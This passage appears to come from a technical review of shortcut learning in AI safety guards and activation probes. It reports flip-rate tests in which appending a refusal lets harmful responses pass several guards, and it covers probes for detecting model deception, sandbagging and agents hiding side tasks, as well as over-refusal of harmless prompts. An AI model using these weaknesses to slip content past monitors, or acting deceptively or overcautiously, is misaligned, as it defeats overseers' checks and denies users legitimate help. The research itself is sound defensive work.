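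Relevance may also fall on an uninformative part of a cue. A guard that processes text from left to right can't interpret "4/10" until it reaches the "10", and in tests by Eshuijs and colleagues, HTA scored the "10" higher than the "4". Vocabulary vectors for "4/10" and "9/10" could then look much the same, although the ratings point to opposite labels. If a guard writes out its reasoning before the verdict, much of the relevance may fall on that reasoning, and the developer would have to trace the relevance further back to find the cue in the user's message.

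## Activation probes tested on datasets they were not trained on

Attribution methods often disagree about a guard model, because a message passes through many layers before the guard reaches a verdict. A linear probe has only one step, so a developer can calculate its attributions exactly. If $h_i$ is one number in the activation, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant, the probe's score is

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i h_i$$

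Each number contributes $w_i h_i$ to the score, which is the sum of these contributions and the constant. A number that is large in every message contributes a lot everywhere without helping to tell messages apart. A developer may therefore prefer to subtract its average first, which gives $w_i(h_i - \bar{h}_i)$. Fomin notes that this is also the SHAP value for a linear classifier. Finding out what each number stands for is harder than calculating its contribution.

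### Exact contributions without meanings

How much each number in an activation contributes to a probe's score depends on the choice of axes. If the activation is (1, 1) and the probe's weights are (1, 1), each number contributes 1 to a score of 2. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same activation becomes (1.41, 0) and the weights also become (1.41, 0), so the first number contributes the entire score. Each message's score is unchanged. Contributions therefore explain a decision only if the axes are meaningful, which is mostly not true of the axes in which a language model stores its activations.

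SAE features are an attempt to find better axes. Fomin trained some probes directly on these features, so that feature *j*, with activity $z_j$, contributes exactly $z_j w_j$. But such a probe is a different classifier from one trained on raw activations. On datasets the probes weren't trained on, the SAE probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the raw probe. For Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe did better, with an accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3%. If a developer deploys one kind of probe but explains the other, the explanation may not describe how the deployed probe classifies its inputs.

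Researchers also have to name the features, usually based on the texts that activate each one most strongly, and these names can be wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that appeared to represent reasoning, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of the features became active when the researchers inserted a few tokens associated with them into text that contained no reasoning. A feature named "harmful role-play" might likewise respond only to the word "imagine".

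*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that anyone who examines thousands of features will find many that correlate with the label by chance. If none of Fomin's 131,072 features were related to harm, about 1,300 would still pass a statistical test with a 1% false alarm rate.

### Clustering a probe's attributions

To apply SpRAy to a probe, a developer would calculate the contributions for all the messages that the probe flags, cluster the messages by their contributions, and read some messages from each cluster. A probe that reads a single token doesn't need the resizing step that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, because activations from one layer of a model always have the same length.

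On raw activations, the squared distance between the attributions of two messages is

$$\sum_i (w_i h_i - w_i h'_i)^2 = \sum_i w_i^2\,(h_i - h'_i)^2$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary distance between the two activations after each axis has been stretched by its weight. Clustering a linear probe's attributions is the same as clustering the activations on these stretched axes. This is still useful because differences that the probe ignores no longer affect the groups. But the stretching depends on the axes too, and an analyst who finds a group can't tell from the numbers what it means.

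SAE features would make the groups easier to interpret. In Fomin's SAE, an average of 47 features are active at a token, so nearly all of a message's contributions are zero. Suppose a feature for e-mail headers contributes 3.0 in each of two flagged messages, and a feature for password requests contributes 0.5. In a third message, the same features contribute 0 and 2.0. The first two messages have a similarity of 1 to each other and only 0.16 to the third. If the e-mail header feature is named correctly, the analyst can see that e-mail headers set the pair apart.

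A search of papers from 2024 to 2026 found no study that clustered a safety probe's attributions, although it may have missed one. The closest precedent is *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which used the activations and gradients of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to group passages of text in which the model predicts the next token in the same way. Two of the groups each appeared to reflect a single mechanism, but a closer analysis of the features found several in each. A cluster of flagged messages could likewise reflect both a shortcut and a legitimate reason for flagging.

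The same study used attribution over SAE features to repair a classifier. The researchers trained a linear classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced set with both genders in both professions, its accuracy was 61.9%. Attribution reduced the search to 67 features. The researchers read text that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and switched them off. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and accuracy in the worst of the four groups rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. The researchers could not do the same with individual neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them.

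This procedure needs no new labels, and in principle the person reading the features doesn't have to suspect a cue beforehand. But the researchers had planted the gender cue themselves, which must have made its features easier to recognise. *SAEBench* (2025) chooses the features automatically, using a second probe trained to predict gender, so someone has to name the cue first.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

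Besides using attribution to examine a classifier's decisions, developers can test whether a probe still works on a dataset it wasn't trained on. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, they train the probe on all the datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been left out once. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the datasets before splitting them, so the training data contains prompts similar to each test prompt.

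Fomin compared the two procedures on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful instructions, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are commands hidden in material that an AI system processes, such as an e-mail. The harmless ones included office e-mails and everyday questions. For the leave-one-out tests, Fomin merged one very small dataset into another, leaving 17. The main probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the user's message.

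| Language model | AUC in ordinary cross-validation | AUC in leave-one-dataset-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores above a random malicious one rose from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 11 when the probe was tested on datasets it was not trained on. This problem did not show up on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets, where the probe's AUC was 0.997. On one of these test sets, a mixture of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, the probe was 94.5% accurate when its training data included the same source and 69.1% accurate when it didn't. On another, accuracy was 97.9% with the same source in the training data and 96.7% without it.

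The failures were hard to predict from results on a similar dataset or another model. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but the probe for Llama-3.1-8B detected 90.8% of the first and only 42.8% of the second when each was missing from its training data. It also flagged 17.4% of the office e-mails. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of prompt injections hidden in the results of software tools, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

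A drop in this test can have causes other than a shortcut. The held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that the other datasets lack, so even a probe that learned no shortcuts could fail on it. Pooling the results can also lower the AUC, because Fomin uses a different probe for each held-out dataset and the pooled AUC compares scores across probes. Suppose one probe gives a malicious prompt 0.3 and a harmless one 0.1, while another gives 0.8 and 0.6. Both rank their own prompts perfectly, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because 0.3 is lower than 0.6. Fomin found that the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, so pooling may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the AUC within a single dataset was as low as 0.655.

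The test can also be too easy. When Fomin left AdvBench and HarmBench out of training together rather than one at a time, detection on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had helped the probe detect harmful prompts in the other. Also, 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset, so some of the "unseen" harmless prompts were in the training data.

The most serious weakness of testing on held-out datasets is that it misses shortcuts the datasets share. If every jailbreak dataset is full of role-play framing, a probe that detects only that framing would pass the test, but it would also flag novelists' harmless role-play requests.

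### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin then looked for the features behind the gap. A classifier trained to predict which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% using raw activations from the last layer, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. The activations therefore contain a lot of information about a prompt's source, which a probe could use as a shortcut whenever a dataset has only one label.

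To find out which features of the SAE probe depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in a probe trained on everything, $w_j$, with its weight when dataset *i* was missing, $w_j^{(-i)}$. The retention score is the smallest ratio:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature's weight is 4.0 in the full probe, stays close to 4.0 when most datasets are missing, but falls to 0.12 without the office e-mails. The feature's retention is 0.12/4.0 = 0.03. If the weight changes sign, retention is negative. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

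There are two types of shortcut. A pure dataset shortcut directly identifies the source of a prompt, such as a feature that detects e-mail formatting. A context-dependent shortcut is active in many datasets, but its link with the label comes from the particular mix of datasets. For example, polite phrasing might occur in all of them and be associated with the harmless label only because one large harmless dataset is full of it. Fomin separated the types by how much more often a feature was active in malicious prompts than in harmless ones. One feature that looked like a good sign of an attack by this measure had a retention of only 3%, so checking how often features occur with each label would not have exposed it.

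Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 (28%) were shortcuts, eight of them pure and six context-dependent. For Gemma-3-27B, the share was 44%. These percentages depend heavily on the score cutoff. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 would have given 14%, and 0.7 would have given 56%. The split between the two types is even less stable, since slightly different rules would have classified between one and eleven of the 14 as context-dependent. The score is therefore better for ranking suspected shortcuts than for estimating how many a probe has.

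Retention can also be misleading about individual features. If only one dataset contains attacks through software tools, a feature that correctly recognises those attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, and so will look like a shortcut. A role-play feature supported by five collections of jailbreaks will keep its weight even if it is a shortcut. A feature can also score low because of one unusual dataset, since the score is a minimum.

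### Explanations weighted by retention

Fomin proposes multiplying each feature's contribution, $z_j w_j$, by its retention, $r_j$, so that explanations emphasise features that hold up across datasets. For example, if a formatting feature contributes 2.0 to a message's score with a retention of 0.03, and a feature for instructions to ignore safety rules contributes 1.2 with a retention of 0.95, their weighted contributions are 0.06 and 1.14.

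| Feature | Contribution | Retention | Contribution × retention | Contribution × (1 − retention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.94 |
| Instruction | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.06 |

The weighting reverses the order, so the explanation lists the instruction first. But the probe hasn't changed, and formatting still did more than the instruction to get the message flagged. The weighted explanation therefore hides what a developer looking for shortcuts needs to see. The last column, which is not part of Fomin's method, would be more useful for this purpose because it puts the suspicious feature first.

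The weighting changed which features ranked in the top 20 for 98.1% of 1,000 sampled prompts. The features that dropped out had a mean retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for their replacements. This increase was inevitable because the new ranking favors features with high retention. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the new explanations more accurate or useful.

Fomin also gives an unweighted example for a real prompt, which asks the chatbot to play an AI from a universe without restrictions and explain how to make energetic materials. The probe scored it 0.896 on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature labelled as toxic role-play contributed the most, at 15.9, while one for chemicals and explosives contributed only 3.2. A feature labelled as non-English text or encodings contributed 10.8, although the prompt is in plain English. Either the non-English label is wrong or the probe was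 responding to something irrelevant.

The ten largest contributions add up to 59.7, but the total score for this prompt is only about 2.2 before the probe converts it to the 0-to-1 scale. The remaining features and the constant must therefore contribute about −57.5. A list of the top ten features can report each listed contribution accurately and still omit nearly everything that lowered the score.

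### Removing the flagged features

Removing the 14 flagged features made almost no difference on the datasets left out of training, though it should have made a clear difference if those features caused the gap. The mean AUC over datasets with both labels fell from 0.867 to 0.866, and Fomin reports the same 0.1-point change for the pooled AUC. Individual datasets moved by up to 2.8 points, some up and some down. Fomin concludes that other features compensated for the removed ones, and explicitly does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

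Compensation is plausible, because a dataset's source leaves traces in many features and 14 is a tiny fraction of those available. But Fomin's experiment would have given the same result if retention had flagged the wrong features, or if the gap came mainly from unfamiliar attacks.

In a broader intervention, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. Average performance on datasets left out of training fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Detection of one set of e-mail attacks improved by 21.4 points, but detection of attacks through software tools fell by 34.4. The directions that identify a prompt's source evidently also carry information about attacks, which may be why the problem is hard to fix. Fomin tried seven remedies in all, including giving small datasets more weight in training, and the best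 gained 0.7 points.

### Sentence form and alarming words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence that probes use shortcuts by changing the prompts instead of the features. They first trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. On HarmBench, which the probes had not seen, they detected 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests, and on AdvBench they detected 0.4% to 43.4%.

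These figures measure how often the probes flagged harmful requests at a fixed threshold, not how well they ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, so poorly placed thresholds may explain some of the failures. Training on so few sources probably explains more. For Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes flagged at most 41.7% of AdvBench, whereas Fomin's similar probe, trained on 16 other datasets, flagged 90.8%.

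A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar sources, nearly matching the probes, so the datasets contained shortcuts the probes could have used. To test whether the probes did use them, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The altered requests were harmless, but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them.

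The researchers then had GPT-4o rephrase the altered requests from two of the datasets without changing their meaning. The probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the rephrased requests as harmless. Since the content was harmless both times, the form of the sentences must have caused most of the false alarms. But a language model wrote both versions, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers did not intend.

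Alarming words also caused errors. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether these harmful and harmless prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The models could therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes had learned to detect something other than harmfulness in the models' activations.

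### Asking the model to classify first

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tried to make the model's own judgement easier to read. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activation at the end of this instruction, and the system then discarded the instruction so that it could not affect the reply. They ran leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 datasets and three language models, comparing the malicious prompts in each held-out dataset with the same pool of harmless prompts.

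The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the AUC was already high. The largest gains came on the datasets where the probes had been weakest. Llama's AUC on HarmBench, for example, rose from 0.809 to 0.911. Asking the model to sort the input into two unexplained classes, "A" and "B", worked almost as well, so the gain did not come from the word "malicious".

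A service would need a strict threshold, and the results were much weaker at one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Llama probe detected an average of 31% of the malicious prompts without the instruction and 51% with it. The "A" and "B" version made detection worse. On one dataset of prompt injections, the probe with the full instruction had an AUC of 0.909 but still missed about 70% of attacks at this threshold. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes recognise harmfulness itself.

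### Probes for lies and deception

Probes meant to detect when a language model lies also have trouble with new datasets, and for these probes researchers have tested more directly whether the features with the largest weights cause this. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B was either honest or deceptive, then tested it on two insider trading scenarios and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The AUC was 0.706 for one trading scenario, 0.874 for the other and 0.606 for sandbagging.

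The researchers described the activations by their principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. Probes limited to the first 100 components but trained on the new scenarios had AUCs of 0.869 to 0.950, so those components contained the information needed to classify the new scenarios. A search using the new scenarios' labels found sets of only 8 to 15 components that worked nearly as well, even when the probe was trained only on the role-play data.

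Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe did not help. Most of these components did not carry over to the new scenarios. A developer could use the top of such a ranking as a list of possible shortcuts, but it would be harmful to treat it as a summary of what deception looks like.

Yoo and Skapars also tried to find the components that generalise without using the new scenarios. A language model read the role-play examples at both extremes of each component, described the contrast and rated how likely it was to generalise. A probe that used the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the first trading scenario, closing 78% of the gap to the search that used the labels. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662 and closed 25% of the gap. The study covers one language model and one training dataset, but it suggests that interpreting a direction can be a better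 way to judge its reliability than looking at its weight.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for specific shortcuts. Lapuschkin also led the work on SpRAy, but here the suspects came from reasoning about how developers train language models. True answers are usually also the more likely ones, they usually agree with the beliefs of whatever character the model is playing, and they usually comply with instructions. The researchers built a dataset for each of these cues in which the cue pointed the wrong way. In the third, for example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

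All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe passed all three after the researchers trained it on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with the instructions. This suggests that the new probe does not rely on the three cues tested, but it may rely on others.

The earlier probes also performed poorly when a model played a character such as a conspiracy theorist. Von Klinski and colleagues first collected true answers under an ordinary system prompt and false ones under a character prompt. A probe could therefore predict the label from the prompt alone, much as it could from a dataset's source in Fomin's collection. When they used the same character prompt for both true and false answers, many of the probes could no longer distinguish them.

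Some failures may have nothing to do with shortcuts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared the scores of probes for different types of deception. According to a summary in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), it found that some types have different representations inside a model, while others overlap heavily. A probe trained on invented facts could therefore learn the right signal for them and still miss a lie by omission. A change of wording can also matter. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes often failed when statements changed from affirmative to negated, because the probes had confused lying with negation.

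### Much more data, and much less

In October 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published a far more encouraging result for deception probes in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source and tried to remove shortcuts as they built the collection. Half of the transcripts contain a lie, and the researchers controlled for length and number of messages. In most transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the first answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive. A probe therefore can't succeed by detecting a bad first answer or by always classifying "yes" as deceptive.

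The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that carried out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another, a setting absent from the training data. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of such tasks, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best language models that read the agents' actions. Performance kept improving as the researchers increased the training data from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. Every sample drew equally on all 28 sources, so this experiment did not test the effect of more varied data.

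Some of the success also depended on choices the researchers made for the test. The system asked each agent a question after every step and compared the probe's score for "yes" with its score for "no". For the longer tasks, the researchers chose a more specific question about hidden side tasks, because vaguer ones led to false alarms. A developer who doesn't know what an agent might do wrong would find it harder to choose such a question.

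The best probes were also more complex than linear probes. On the agent built from the language model Kimi K3, combinations of linear probes had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for two designs that use activations from many layers and tokens together. One of these designs is a small transformer, whose score is not a weighted sum of activations. A developer therefore could not compute exact attributions, as with a linear probe, and would again have to choose an approximate method.

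In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied the case where developers have only one to ten examples of the behaviour they want to detect but plenty of normal examples. They trained probes to detect spam e-mails and dishonest answers. Adding hundreds or thousands of normal examples, instead of keeping the two classes equal in size, raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty.

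Most of these tests used examples from the same dataset as the training data, where a shortcut would have helped the probe. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra normal examples raised the AUC by only 0.012 and slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate. With so few positive examples, a probe has little basis for distinguishing what makes them spam from other features they share.

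The researchers also used a language model to write more positive examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but performance fell when they multiplied it by 10 or 20. The probes had apparently begun to detect the style of the generated text, which appeared only in the positive training examples.

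## Counterfactual tests of guard models

A counterfactual test needs no access to a guard's weights or activations, so a developer can run one on a guard available only as an online service. The developer also doesn't have to choose between attribution methods that disagree.

### Editing the cue and counting changed verdicts

The developer starts with messages whose correct labels are known, and adds, removes or rewords the suspected cue in each one. The correct label has to stay the same. The flip rate is the share of messages on which the guard's verdict changes. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, write it as

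$$p_{\text{flip}}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[g(x_i) \neq g(T(x_i))\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of *n* messages, $T(x_i)$ is its edited version and *g* is the guard's verdict. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they agree. A guard that changes its verdict on 30 of 200 messages has a flip rate of 15%.

That figure means little without a comparison, because almost any edit will push a few borderline messages across the threshold. The developer also makes control edits, which change the text in a similar way but leave out the cue. If adding a refusal flips 15% of verdicts and adding an unrelated sentence flips 14%, the guard is sensitive to added text in general, not to refusals.

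The flip rate is also misleading if the edit changes whether a message is harmful. Suppose a developer removes the role-play frame from 200 harmful messages and accidentally makes 20 of them harmless. A perfect guard would change its verdict on those 20, for a flip rate of 10%, while a useless guard that flags everything would have a flip rate of zero. The insults that Ebert and colleagues inserted into harmless comments could also have changed the correct labels. Someone should check the labels of the edited messages, preferably without seeing the guard's verdicts.

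Some guards can give different verdicts on the same text. If a guard blocks a message with a probability of 0.6, two identical calls will disagree 48% of the time, so an edit with no effect at all could produce a flip rate of 48%. For such guards, Demirkiran and Ernstberger measure the average change in the probability of blocking:

$$\Delta_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\Pr[g(T(x_i))=\text{block}] - \Pr[g(x_i)=\text{block}]\Big\}$$

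They estimate it by calling the guard several times on each version, mixing the order of the calls so that a gradual change in the service doesn't look like an effect of the edit.

### Association and effect

Ravuru and Srivastava found that a cue can predict the correct labels in a dataset even if the classifier doesn't use it. A cue can also correlate with the guard's outputs without causing them, because it often occurs with something else the guard uses. Demirkiran and Ernstberger treat both kinds of association as reasons to run a counterfactual test, but don't accept either as a substitute for one.

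Researchers tested guards for AI agents, which approve or block each action before the agent carries it out. In one benchmark, attackers' instructions appear inside a tag that marks outside information. The tag appeared in the history before all 352 unsafe actions, but also before 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard, blocked 74.5% of the safe actions with the tag in their history and 0.4% of those without it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the gap was 10 percentage points.

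The researchers then edited 64 actions, half of them safe. Rewording the tag lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 8.3 points, and replacing the names of the agent's tools with meaningless codes raised it by 11.5. A control edit that changed only the spacing lowered it by 1.6. For Luna, rewording the tag had no net effect, and the other two edits each raised the rate by about one point. Luna's 10-point gap therefore poorly predicted its response to rewording the tag.

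When the researchers made both edits at once, Haiku's blocking rate fell by only 2.6 points, because the effects largely cancelled out. A developer who tested the two cues only together could have concluded that neither mattered.

These results don't show that Haiku relied on anything irrelevant. The new tag stated more explicitly that the information came from an untrusted source, and the coded names may have made the tools' purpose less clear. The edit reworded the tag instead of removing it, so it did not test how much the tag's presence mattered. The researchers acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether the edits preserved the correct labels.

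### Refusals inside harmful answers

Feng and colleagues provide a clearer case because their edit leaves the harmful content unchanged. They first counted labels in two training sets. WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled harmless. In GR-Train, the training set for the GuardReasoner family of guards, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

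This pattern probably arises because developers often collect harmless responses from language models trained to refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without that training. Even if every label is correct, a guard trained on these examples could learn to treat any response containing a refusal as harmless, whatever else it contains.

To test this, the researchers took responses labelled harmful and added a short refusal to each. They left the prompt and the rest of the response unchanged, so a reader would still get the harmful material. They used three different refusals and, as controls, three sentences that were not refusals. A response counted as flipped if at least one of the three sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

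The main test used 282 harmful responses. The number in each guard's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Guard | Refusals in its training data | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | All labelled harmless | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Nearly all labelled harmless | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Nearly all labelled harmless | 16.0% | 5.7% |
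| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not disclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not disclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not disclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not disclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | More varied safe responses | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | More varied safe responses | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These percentages are shares of all harmful responses, including those the guard had missed from the start. WildGuard caught only 67.4% of the unedited responses, so the refusals reversed 56% of its correct detections. On a second test set of 394 harmful responses, WildGuard's flip rate was 54.8%.

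The control sentences show that added text alone can't explain WildGuard's result. In a further test of WildGuard, the effect grew as the added words expressed a refusal more completely, and a fragment that expressed no refusal had no effect. This makes it less likely that the guard was responding to a single word.

Five of the guards also report whether a response is a refusal. When an added sentence flipped the verdict from harmful to harmless, the refusal verdict also changed in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. This suggests that many responses passed as harmless for some reason other than the guard mistaking them for refusals.

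Within each family, the smaller guard was generally easier to mislead. Its flip rate, averaged over two datasets and several positions of the added sentence, was 6 to 7.5 points higher than that of the larger one. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), an earlier study of general-purpose language models as safety judges, found no such consistent advantage for larger models. It showed 11 models a response next to a copy with an added apology and asked which was safer, where the correct answer was that they were equally safe.

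The researchers scored each model by taking the share of comparisons won by the copy with the apology and subtracting the share won by the original. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 points because it nearly always preferred the apology, while Command R tended to prefer the original and scored −49. Command R Plus, a larger model from the same company, was more robust, with a score of −2. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was less robust than the 8-billion-parameter version, scoring 66 to its 48. These models are now old, but the results show that the same edit can push different models in opposite directions.

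Comparing near-identical responses probably exaggerates the apology's practical effect, since no other difference can affect the judge's choice. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points on average.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also point out that checking a judge against human labels may not reveal the problem if most safe responses in the test data contain an apology. Datasets like WildGuardMix have the same weakness because they contain no responses that combine a refusal with harmful content.

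### Switching off part of a guard

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut from seven of the guards without retraining them. They left out the two Nemotron guards, which had shown little sign of it. For each guard, they looked for a small set of attention heads and neurons to switch off. A program adjusted a gate for each component, either open or closed, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(M) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sc}}(1-M) + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

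*M* is the set of gates. The first term is small when the components with open gates reproduce correct outputs. The second is small when the components with closed gates, run alone, reproduce the mistaken outputs that the refusals caused. The third penalises closing many gates. For most of the guards, the program learned from 300 examples in which a refusal flipped the verdict, plus 150 ordinary examples that the guard should handle as before.

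The researchers then permanently switched off the components with closed gates, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total. The mean flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The program had learned from refusals in only one position, but the rate also fell for other positions and on a dataset not used in the search. The guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

The researchers report that ordinary performance was broadly preserved, based mainly on F1, a score that combines recall (here the share of harmful responses that the guard flags) with precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful). Calculating precision from the published F1 and recall gives a less favourable picture for some guards:

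| Guard | Flip rate, before and after | Recall, before and after | Precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7%, 2.9% | 67%, 72% | 87%, 81% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7%, 11.7% | 74%, 77% | 83%, 76% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0%, 8.5% | 76%, 78% | 84%, 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1%, 0.4% | 64%, 77% | 70%, 56% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4%, 0.4% | 62%, 77% | 83%, 71% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9%, 0.4% | 77%, 73% | 76%, 73% |
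| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0%, 0.0% | 81%, 82% | 77%, 76% |

Both versions of Llama Guard 3 flagged more harmful responses after the change, but also many more harmless ones. A guard that flags more of everything is harder to flip with any added sentence, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with refusals. Both guards' flip rates after the change are far below their original control rates of 4.6% and 4.3%, which supports this explanation. Repeating the control edits on the altered guards would help separate the two effects.

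A flip rate should never be the only measure of a repair. In another experiment, the researchers switched off only neurons in WildGuard, and the flip rate fell to zero, but the guard then caught just 30% of harmful responses. Switching off only attention heads preserved the guard's ordinary performance but left a flip rate of 16%.

### More varied safe responses

NVIDIA's two Nemotron guards were trained on data derived from a dataset described in *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had collected responses from Mistral 7B, an older language model that often complied with harmful requests, so the dataset initially contained few refusals. They therefore had another model, Gemma 2, write 5,200 safe responses to harmful prompts. Some of these refuse directly, while others offer a different kind of help, explain why the request is dangerous, give educational information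 or move the conversation to a safer subject.

This would plausibly weaken the shortcut. If almost every safe response to a harmful prompt contains the same few refusal phrases, a guard can classify most of them by those phrases. If many safe responses explain or redirect without those phrases, the guard needs to learn something about what a response provides. However, the added responses are all safe, so the guard doesn't learn from them that a refusal can accompany harmful content. It would learn that more directly from harmful responses that have refusals added and are still labelled harmful.

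The low flip rates of the Nemotron guards fit this explanation but don't prove it. These guards also differ from WildGuard and GuardReasoner in their underlying language models, their other training examples and how their developers produced the labels. Only two guards represent the more varied data, and both come from the same company. Qwen3Guard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B had only slightly higher flip rates, and their training data is not public.

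Ghosh and colleagues report that adding the refusal data improved their guard's performance, but they measured ordinary classification, not resistance to added refusals. To establish the cause, someone would have to train the same language model twice, with and without the varied responses, and run the counterfactual test on both versions. A third version, trained with 5,200 plain refusals instead, would show whether variety matters or whether any additional safe responses would have the same effect.

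### Harmless requests with alarming words

A guard can make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text because it contains words such as "kill" or "bomb". The standard test for this is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten groups of 25. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech. Others mention violence in a video game, ask what a dangerous word means, or ask for private details about a fictional character.

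XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. The question about killing a Python process, for example, has a counterpart about killing a person. The alarming word stays the same while the correct label changes, which is the reverse of the refusal test. A guard that responds only to the word will give both prompts the same verdict, so it must get one of them wrong.

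Röttger and colleagues wrote the prompts to test chatbots, not guard models. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when it ran with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot) and 14% without it. The researchers attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models were too sensitive to particular words.

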